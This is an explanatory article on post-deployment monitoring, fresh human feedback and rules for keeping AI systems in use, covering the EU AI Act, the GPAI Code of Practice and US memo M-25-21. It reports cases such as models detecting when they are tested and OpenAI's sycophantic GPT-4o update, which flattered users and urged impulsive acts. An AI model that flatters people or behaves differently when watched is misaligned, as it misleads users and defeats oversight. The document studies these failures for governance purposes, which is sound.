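# Post-deployment monitoring and fresh human feedback as conditions for keeping an AI system in use

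## What does it mean to make continued deployment conditional?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after it has entered real use. Developers do most of their testing before release, but some laws and policy proposals add obligations after it. A few include a continuation condition, a rule that lets a system stay in use only while someone keeps collecting specified evidence about it and the results stay within specified limits. The condition can bind the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

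*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, gives three reasons to keep checking a system after release: developers run pre-release tests mostly in controlled settings, the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next, and some models have detected when they were being tested. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, from basic functionality to large-scale social impact, and lists as open questions who should monitor, how often and by what methods.

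Developers use human judgments to train the model, and operators later use them as evidence of whether it is still performing well. In both cases the judgments were made at a particular time and can become outdated. Much of the difficulty with continuation conditions is working out how long the judgments remain valid.

### A benefits assistant and its first year

Suppose an assistant advises the public on welfare benefits. People ask it whether they qualify, how much they would receive, which form to fill in and which changes they must report. If it gets one of these wrong, a claimant may miss out on money or have to pay some back. This example is hypothetical, but it closely resembles GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) launched in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. GDS both built and runs the chatbot, which uses Anthropic's Claude models, so provider and deployer can be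 hard to distinguish in practice. Benefits were among the three subjects most in demand after a quiet release in March, according to GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

Even if the assistant passes every test on its release date, the claimants using it may be different people within a year. GDS tried its chatbot on hundreds of invited users in 2023, and by spring 2026 anyone with the app could use it. People who join a pilot probably write clearer questions than someone who has just lost a job, and wording can affect the answer. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* describes a municipal chatbot that gave no informative answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered in detail once the auditors reordered the words. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities,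 or with English as a second language, could be at a disadvantage.

Benefit rules change too, sometimes within days. A US government shutdown in 2025 left the November payments of SNAP, the federal food benefit, in doubt. Guarino's *Getting official state updates to 370,000 SNAP recipients during the shutdown* describes how a benefits app followed state agencies' websites in real time to keep its users informed. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an assessment by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that some general chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current and gave a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four.

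The model underlying a deployed system can also change. GDS designed GOV.UK Chat so that it can move to new models as they appear. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists three more removals less than a month later. Developers who connect their own products to the retired models kept access, so a deployer can sometimes choose when to switch.

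People's expectations of the assistant may also change. GDS cites figures from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year before. After the 2023 test, Government Digital Service (2024) found that nearly 70% of 157 respondents called the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports figures of 73% and 64% for the later app pilot, although accuracy had risen from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Higher expectations might explain why approval changed so little when the answers improved. So might slow replies, a different set of users, or chance, since the later survey had only 45 responses.

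### How human feedback trains a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Labellers then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developer uses these records, called preference data, to train a separate reward model. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, because asking people to rate every answer during training would be impractical. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

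Most reward models use a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the probability of the labellers' actual choices as high as possible. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so scores of 3 and 2 mean the same as 103 and 102, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

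This limitation matters for the benefits assistant. A labeller who sees two wrong answers about housing support may still pick one, and Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, without being correct. The labeller has made a relative judgment, but deciding to keep the assistant running requires an absolute judgment about whether it is good enough.

Preference data is also a sample of particular people, tasks and outputs at a particular time. The people are often paid labellers following a buyer's written instructions, and the tasks are questions written by the buyer or the labellers. The outputs come from the model the developer had at the time. This part of the data goes out of date fastest, because comparisons help most when they cover answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks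 of weekly batches, and Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in fourteen stages. Developers now get some of their preference data from other AI models, which costs far less, though the leading labs still value human data highly and outsiders do not know the proportions. An AI judge's preferences also reflect a particular time, since its own training stopped at some point.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that the usual training methods assume preferences stay fixed. New information, a change in who is answering or a cultural trend can break that assumption. The algorithm then treats the disagreement between old and new choices as noise and gives both equal weight. Their experiments simulate this preference drift, so they show how it could affect training but not how often it happens. Feedback can also become outdated when claimants' preferences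 stay the same. If the assistant moves to a new model that answers differently, the old comparisons are about answers it no longer gives.

### Monitoring, feedback and audit

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether to keep the assistant running. Monitoring shows whether the system is working and safe. Fresh feedback records what people judge good now. In an external audit, someone independent of the provider and the deployer judges whether the system meets a stated standard. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, although they overlap in practice, since a monitoring dashboard may well count thumbs-down ratings. GOV.UK Chat, for instance, combines automated tests, expert review of conversation logs and live tracking that flags possible problems for a person to check, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) from the Government Digital Service (GDS). The experts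 come from GDS and other departments, so their review is not an external audit.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised business owners on city rules and later answered general questions about city services, shows how much a deployer's monitoring results can differ from user feedback and an audit. The city's technology office reported every week that more than 95% of answers were accurate. Of the 70 users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in July and August 2025, 50 chose thumbs down. When the New York City Comptroller's auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, the chatbot refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second time.

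Part of the gap came from using different denominators. Using all questions asked as the denominator, the auditors put accuracy for August at between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office also reported about 2.25% negative feedback, while the auditors reported 71%. Both figures are consistent with the same fifty negative ratings, which the office divided by the roughly 2,200 questions asked and the auditors divided by the 70 people who had rated anything. Neither figure is a good estimate of what users in general thought.

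Users can also reject a system that does well on its provider's measures. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said made fewer factual errors. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* reported a backlash that forced the company to bring back the older model. OpenAI (2026) attributed the reversal to a subset of paying users, some of whom wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model. Fortune (2026) reported that the protests resumed when the company set a final retirement date for GPT-4o. The protests show that some users were strongly attached to the model, but they provide little evidence of how many were.

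Users may also approve of a faulty system. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the fault to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which can favour agreeable answers. The user trial also counted thumbs, so it shared this weakness. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and began to roll the update back four days after the release started. A benefits assistant with the same fault might tell claimants that they qualify because that is what they hope to hear. GOV.UK Chat had a milder version of the problem in 2023, when most users were satisfied although the answers were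 less accurate than Government Digital Service (2024) requires for the site.

An audit describes the system as it was when the assessor tested it. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and in a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent. An assessor who tested such a model only once would have graded whichever answer it gave that day. Full Fact scored factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, but not whether the people asking would have found the answers useful, so even a perfect score would not show that the answers were useful to them.

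### The five parts of a continuation condition

A workable condition has to settle five matters in advance. The figures for the benefits assistant below are illustrative.

| Part | What it settles | Example for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What someone must measure | Expert scores for a random sample of real answers, plus claimants' ratings of the same answers |
| Freshness | How recent the evidence must be, and which changes void it | No older than 30 days; void after a new model or a new benefit rule |
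| Limit | Which results are acceptable | At least 90% of answers accurate |
| Decision-maker | Who determines that a breach has occurred | An official outside the team that runs the assistant |
| Consequence | What follows a breach | Return to an earlier version, block the affected topics, or switch off and refer people to a helpline |

The parts depend on one another more than the table shows. An accuracy limit of 90% means little unless the rule also defines how to count accurate answers. GDS's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, so an answer that covers half the question usually fails. New York's technology office left answers rated "Room for Improvement" out of its accuracy rate. A 90% limit would therefore be much stricter under GDS's method than under New York's.

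Sample size matters for the same reason. With 45 responses, an approval rate of 73% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way, even if the respondents were a random sample. If a rule ended the service when approval fell below 70%, operators could not tell from so few responses whether approval had really fallen below that level or the result was due to chance.

The conditions should require new evidence after certain events as well as at fixed intervals. Thirty-day-old evidence may be good enough if little has changed, but a new benefit rule may make it worthless overnight. Who makes the decision can also matter more than the numbers. OpenAI's expert testers had raised doubts before the April update, but the people who weighed those doubts against the favourable user data worked for the company that wanted to ship it.

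### A duty to monitor and a rule that stops a system

A duty to monitor requires someone to collect evidence but can leave open what happens next. Without a rule for when to stop using a system, it can stay in use for years despite evidence of failure. Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act starts from a duty to monitor, while a US rule for federal agencies explicitly orders them to stop using certain systems that fall short.

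New York City's MyCity chatbot went live in autumn 2023. In early 2024 journalists at The Markup and THE CITY showed that it gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law, such as taking a cut of employees' tips. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to more subjects. In December 2025 the New York City Comptroller recommended structured testing to find the chatbot's flaws. The audit summary, *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), records that the technology office disagreed with all seven recommendations, including this one. The chatbot went offline in early February 2026, after a new mayor who was looking for savings called it "functionally unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By then the city had weekly monitoring, user ratings and an audit, but no rule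 made the chatbot's continued use depend on any of them.

OpenAI acted much faster over its sycophantic update, but it did so by choice, and another company might have waited. A continuation condition takes some of that choice away. It needs a trigger for missing or out-of-date evidence as well as one for bad results. Otherwise, an operator could protect a system by measuring less, and a tool that nobody had measured could run indefinitely. In New York, for example, state auditors following up on a 2023 audit of the city's use of AI found that its technology office had yet to complete its work on monitoring accuracy and bias, Smart Cities Dive reported.

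## What does the EU AI Act require after release?

The EU AI Act requires providers of some AI systems to monitor them for as long as they are in use. A system's place on the market does not depend directly on the results, but bad results can trigger other duties, which can end with the provider withdrawing the system or a national authority banning it.

The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, before the main rules for high-risk systems had taken effect, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules and loosened the rule on monitoring plans.

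### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act requires post-market monitoring only from providers of high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. Most chatbots fit neither description, so their providers have no such duty.

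*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives applications for public benefits as an example of where it may be hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone. Annex III of the Act covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The benefits assistant probably falls just outside this wording if it only explains the rules to the public. Article 72, the Act's monitoring provision, would then not apply to it, even if it gave many wrong answers.

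Suppose a benefits agency in an EU country builds a more ambitious version that assesses each claimant's eligibility and passes the result to a caseworker. This assistant would very probably be high-risk. Because the agency both builds and runs it, it would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

### Article 72, paragraph by paragraph

Article 72(1) of the amended EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. It sets no minimum for how often providers must measure or how many outputs they must check, and it doesn't specify which methods to use.

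The main duty, in the second paragraph, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and it must allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider must meet all of them before release, so the duty amounts to checking that the system still meets them.

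Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, if the benefits assistant's results fed a separate fraud-detection model, a mistake about an honest claimant's income could make them look suspicious.

The paragraph exempts the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities that deploy high-risk systems. The systems themselves are still covered, so the provider of a face-recognition tool for the police must monitor it, but may have to do so without data on how it performed in real investigations, which is probably the most useful evidence. Deployers that use such tools to identify people from recorded footage must send annual reports to the national authorities, but the reports may also leave out sensitive operational data.

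The third paragraph requires a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation that the provider draws up before release. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026, but the amendment instead requires it to publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council describe the new template as voluntary and argue that providers will be freer to fit their monitoring to their organisation. The drafting is slightly untidy, since the fourth paragraph still refers to providers "using the template".

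That fourth paragraph is meant to avoid duplication. Providers of medical devices and certain other products often already run a monitoring system under the law for those products. They may add the AI Act's elements to it, as long as the result gives people equivalent protection. Financial institutions have the same option for their Annex III credit and insurance systems. The 2026 amendment removed machinery from this arrangement. The Commission must instead write matching requirements on monitoring and incidents into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

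### From monitoring data to withdrawal

The rules on responding to bad results are outside Article 72, beginning with Article 9 on risk management. Article 9 requires providers to review their risk assessment throughout the system's life, using post-market monitoring data. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the provider judges what is acceptable and the Act sets no numerical limit. If the agency's checks showed that the assistant wrongly rejected 4% of disabled claimants and 1% of everyone else, the agency would have to evaluate the difference as a risk and try to reduce it, but it would not have crossed any fixed limit.

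The same finding could trigger Article 20. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall gets the system back from deployers or takes it out of service. Because "reason to consider" is enough, a provider cannot avoid the duty by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion from its own data. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If it learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

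Deployers have less choice than providers about stopping. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use even while the system is being corrected.

The threshold for suspension is fairly high, because EU product law defines a risk as potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. An occasional wrong answer about housing support would not qualify, but the persistent gap between disabled and other claimants might. The agency would have to notice the gap itself, because it is both provider and deployer. Separate organisations could each report problems with the other's work, but here one team would have to warn another in the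 same agency. Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months, so an investigator would have some records to examine.

A provider that changes its system may need to assess it again. Before release, every high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer just keeps using the system. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example and treats the modified system as a new AI system.

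Changes that the provider foresaw and planned in its first assessment are not substantial modifications. If an agency designed its benefits assistant to move to new language models, as GDS did with its own assistant, it could argue that every switch was planned. It is unclear whether a general intention to use newer models would be enough. A Commission text on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, lists guidelines on substantial modification among those still in preparation.

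Even a compulsory reassessment might not involve anyone outside the provider. For Annex III systems other than biometric ones, providers do the assessment themselves. Biometric systems and many Annex I products may need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a member state for the task. Under Article 44, these certificates last at most five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III systems, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending one. The body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. The benefits assistant would have no certificate and therefore no expiry date.

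### Serious incidents and the authorities' response

Serious incidents have their own deadlines. Under Article 73, a provider must report them to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products already on the market. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
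- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if necessary to meet the deadline.

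The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An operator rushing to roll back a bad update, as OpenAI was, would be wise to save a copy of the faulty version first.

For the benefits assistant, it is hard to tell when wrong answers become a breach of fundamental-rights law. One mistaken rejection probably is not a breach, but a pattern of worse results for disabled people could amount to discrimination, and nobody can report that pattern until someone has measured it. The academic article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about what makes an incident serious. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but its draft, *Draft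 Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), came out in September. The draft presents the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, which will work only if providers recognise such patterns as reportable.

Once it receives a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Even without a report, an authority must evaluate whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk (Article 79). If the system does not comply, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other countries' authorities and the Commission normally have three months to object before the measure counts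 as justified. Article 82 also allows an authority to demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

Which regulator handles the case can depend on who made the underlying model. If the agency builds its assistant on another company's model, the national authority is responsible. If it buys a finished assistant from the model's developer, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises the developer, and the national authority still supervises the agency as a deployer. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the model. It also allows the AI Office to impose periodic penalties on companies that resist an investigation or ignore its decisions.

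### Performance data, not preference data

The Act does not require fresh human preference data. Article 72 requires performance data that lets the provider evaluate compliance with the requirements in Section 2, and none of those requirements concerns users' satisfaction, ratings or choices between two outputs. A provider that measured accuracy automatically and never asked claimants for their opinions could comply if its measurements were good enough.

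Human judgments can still be useful evidence. Having experts score a sample of real decisions may be the best way to measure the benefits assistant's accuracy, and complaints may reveal a risk nobody had thought to test. But these are judgments about whether a decision was right. Data on which style of explanation claimants now prefer would have no obvious place in a compliance evaluation.

Old preference data might indirectly cause a compliance problem. Article 10 requires a high-risk system's training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose. If the agency had fine-tuned its assistant on the choices of a few hundred pilot users, and later claimants judged answers very differently, an authority could argue that the data no longer met this standard. That argument would be novel, and it would be weaker if the preference data came from the developer of the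 underlying model, since Article 10 binds the provider of the high-risk system.

Under the Act, an assistant that wrongly tells claimants they qualify must therefore be corrected, however popular it is. This gives some protection against the fault in OpenAI's flattering update. But an accurate assistant can stay in service even if claimants dislike it, so the Act does little for people who find such a system confusing or humiliating to use, unless the problem amounts to a risk to their fundamental rights.

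### Is monitoring itself a condition of staying on the market?

The EU AI Act makes monitoring compulsory, but it enforces monitoring through the provider's other duties rather than as a separate condition for keeping a system in use. A system's permission does not lapse when its provider misses a round of checks, and results do not expire after a set number of months. The US rule for federal agencies, by comparison, requires an agency to stop using a system that does not comply with the rule's minimum practices.

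A provider that fails to monitor is still breaking the law. Article 17 makes post-market monitoring part of the quality management system that every provider of a high-risk system must have, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so the benefits agency might face no fine. For companies supervised by the AI Office, the amendment makes breaching any applicable provision of the Act punishable.

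A system can also be taken off the market for lack of monitoring. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which Section 2 requires to be complete. A provider without a plan therefore has a non-conforming system and must correct or withdraw it under Article 20. An authority that finds the plan missing during an Article 79 evaluation can order the provider to do the same. In practice, the provider would usually get a chance to write the plan first.

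The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on someone noticing a problem. Article 72 does not require providers to send routine monitoring results to anyone. An authority can ask for documents, but it needs a reason to look, and a provider that measures less will find fewer reasons to act. As with New York's MyCity chatbot, people outside the provider may well be the first to notice a problem.

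### When the duties apply

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives implementation dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The dates in the official text are less uniform because the amendment postponed only some of the linked duties.

| Duties | Annex III systems | Annex I products |
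|---|---|---|
| Risk management, correction and withdrawal, deployers' duties (Articles 9, 20 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally 2 August 2026, in effect 2 December 2027 | Formally 2 August 2026, in effect 2 August 2028 |
| Authorities' powers over AI systems that present a risk (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

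The second row explains why secondary sources disagree. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the amendment did not change the general application date, except for provisions with their own dates. Articles 72 and 73 have no separate date, so Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that they have applied to providers of Annex I products since 2 August 2026.

This reading of the list of dates is correct, but it leaves out two other provisions. The rules the EU postponed include those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A system on sale in late 2026 therefore appears to have no enforceable monitoring duty under the Act, and the Parliament's dates are the ones to plan by.

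Article 111 could keep some systems outside the Act for years. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline may keep supplying units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities and has no end date for private deployers. A benefits assistant that went live in early 2027 could therefore run for more than three years without an Article 72 monitoring duty, while the benefit rules and the claimants might both change. A recruitment tool released at the same time could run unmonitored for as long as its provider left the design alone. The exemption may discourage improvements, since a significant change would make the full rules apply.

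### The argument over the delay

The EU postponed the rules mainly because the tools for complying with them were not ready. The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn broad requirements such as "accuracy" into something a company can test. Providers that follow these standards are legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Some member states were also late in setting up their authorities. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs significantly and risk the rules not being applied effectively.

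This argument is reasonable for providers that would otherwise have to guess. Evaluating "continuous compliance" with a requirement is hard when nobody has yet put it into technical terms, and 27 countries might each have interpreted it differently. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI for credit decisions that fall under Annex III, welcomed the extra time.

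The case for a voluntary template is similar, because a scheme that suits a maker of surgical robots may not suit a small recruitment firm. The amendment also lets more small companies meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, which only the smallest could do before.

However, the delay leaves people affected by Annex III systems without the protections for 16 more months, and people affected by AI in Annex I products for another year. The exemption for existing systems extends the gap further, because providers can release new ones right up to the deadline. If the template is voluntary and every provider designs its own plan, authorities will also find it harder to compare two similar systems or notice that one provider is measuring far less than another. The new guidance may arrive only three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, whereas the original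 template was due six months before them.

The shortage of standards seems a better reason to postpone the full conformity assessment than to postpone basic monitoring. A provider can count errors, keep logs and report a death without a European standard. Records from those 16 months would also have shown the standards bodies which failures happen in practice. The amendment partly reflects this, since it allows the Commission to relax certain requirements for products where existing law protects people equally well, but not those on monitoring and incident reporting.

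### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Rules already apply to general-purpose AI models, such as Claude or GPT, which can do many different tasks and which other organisations build into their own systems. Article 72 does not cover these models, but their providers have had other duties since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

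The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable models. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, and track and report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm act legal, describes the Commission's template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

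Most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code, which dates from July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance, though it does not carry the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. Signatories commit to post-market monitoring to check whether a model's systemic risks are still acceptable. The Code lists end-user feedback as one possible method, along with anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, and watching public forums for patterns of misuse. None of these is compulsory in every case. Systemic risks are things like help with making biological weapons or loss of human control, so widespread dislike of a model would not by itself require its provider to act under this part of the Code.

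Signatories explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. For example, further training or new tools might have changed what the model can do, people might be using it in new ways, or a serious incident might have exposed a gap. New research might also show that the original tests were poor. When the signatory plans the change, it must finish the update before releasing the new version.

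Measure 7.6 also requires a signatory to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. This is the closest the EU's rules come to specifying how recent the evidence must be. For an unchanged model, however, the six-month deadline does not apply, and a change in how people use it would require an update only if it came to the provider's attention and counted as material.

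*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that providers decide for themselves what counts as a material change. The paper focuses on models that companies use only internally, which may change continuously with no release date to prompt a fresh assessment and no outside users to notice a problem. Providers of public models have the same discretion, but researchers, journalists and customers can challenge how they use it.

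The Code also sets a condition for keeping a model in use, which Article 72 does not. Signatories commit to keep a model available only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. But each signatory sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how signatories must divide responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks.

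Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 93 it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. It may first open a discussion in which the provider can offer commitments. A provider that refuses the request can be fined.

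A withdrawal would also affect everyone who had built on the model. The benefits agency would need a replacement quickly, and perhaps a new conformity assessment before it could use one. As the provider of a system that uses someone else's model, the agency can also complain to the Commission if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for doing so. The agency's monitoring data could then become evidence about the model as well as about its own assistant.

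## Which rules require a system to be stopped when monitoring fails?

US federal agencies that use AI for certain important decisions must follow seven minimum practices, including monitoring, and stop using any system that does not comply. This requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies.

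The memorandum covers AI that agencies buy as well as AI they build. It excludes AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices. OMB issued it on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies a year to comply. Many of the practices were already in the Biden-era memorandum of March 2024 that it replaced.

### Which uses are high-impact?

The seven practices apply only to "high-impact" AI. M-25-21 defines this as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

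- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding whether someone can keep a benefit. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can disagree. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision.

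If a US federal agency used the benefits assistant to assess each claimant's eligibility, that use would be on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency could still argue that the caseworker makes the decision and that the assistant's output is not a principal basis for it. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, but according to a footnote, AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. Whether the use counts as high-impact may therefore depend on how carefully caseworkers check the assistant's results, which people outside the agency can't easily see.

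### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
2. complete an impact assessment, which a colleague who did not help develop the system reviews and an accountable official signs
3. monitor the system's performance and possible harms
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
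6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and use it in decisions about the system

The monitoring practice consists of testing and periodic human review, "where feasible". Agencies must design it to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes to its context of use or its data, so tracking only crashes and response times would not be enough. For the benefits assistant, it would need to detect events such as a switch to a new language model, a wave of newly unemployed claimants and a change in the benefit rules.

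OMB defines a "significant modification" as an update to an AI system, or to the conditions in which people use it, that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This is close to a definition of stale evidence. Agencies must explain in the impact assessment how they will reassess the system after such a change, but OMB lets each agency decide how often to carry out routine checks.

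Unlike the EU AI Act, M-25-21 makes a channel for human feedback one of the conditions for keeping a system in use. OMB suggests watching people use the system, inviting open comments, surveying users after a transaction or holding public hearings. None of these methods involves choosing between two outputs, so they would not normally produce preference data. The memorandum also sets no minimum number of responses and no maximum age for them. An agency could probably comply with a comment form that hardly anyone filled in, provided it considered the few comments it received.

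Agencies may need OMB's clearance for even a simple survey under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law on collecting information from the public. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* argues that in practice agencies generally don't consult the public, and that they apply the high-impact label inconsistently.

### The clause that stops a system

An agency whose high-impact use of AI does not comply with the minimum practices "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Because this covers only the AI functionality, a benefits agency could switch off its eligibility scores and keep its application website running.

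Missing practices trigger this clause, however well the system performs. Suppose one agency has an accurate assistant that nobody monitors, and another carefully monitors an assistant that gets one answer in five wrong. The first agency must stop using its assistant, while the second must respond with "appropriate mitigations" and stop if it cannot properly reduce the risks. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires the second agency to have a plan for discontinuing AI that does not perform at an appropriate level. But OMB does not define that level, so the agency could decide that 80% accuracy is good enough. The EU AI Act has roughly the opposite emphasis, with bad results as the main trigger for withdrawal.

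Enforcement is also weak. Agencies must be ready to report their practices to OMB, but the memorandum sets no penalty for continuing to use a non-compliant system. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not rely on it in court to have the assistant switched off.

### Waivers and pilots

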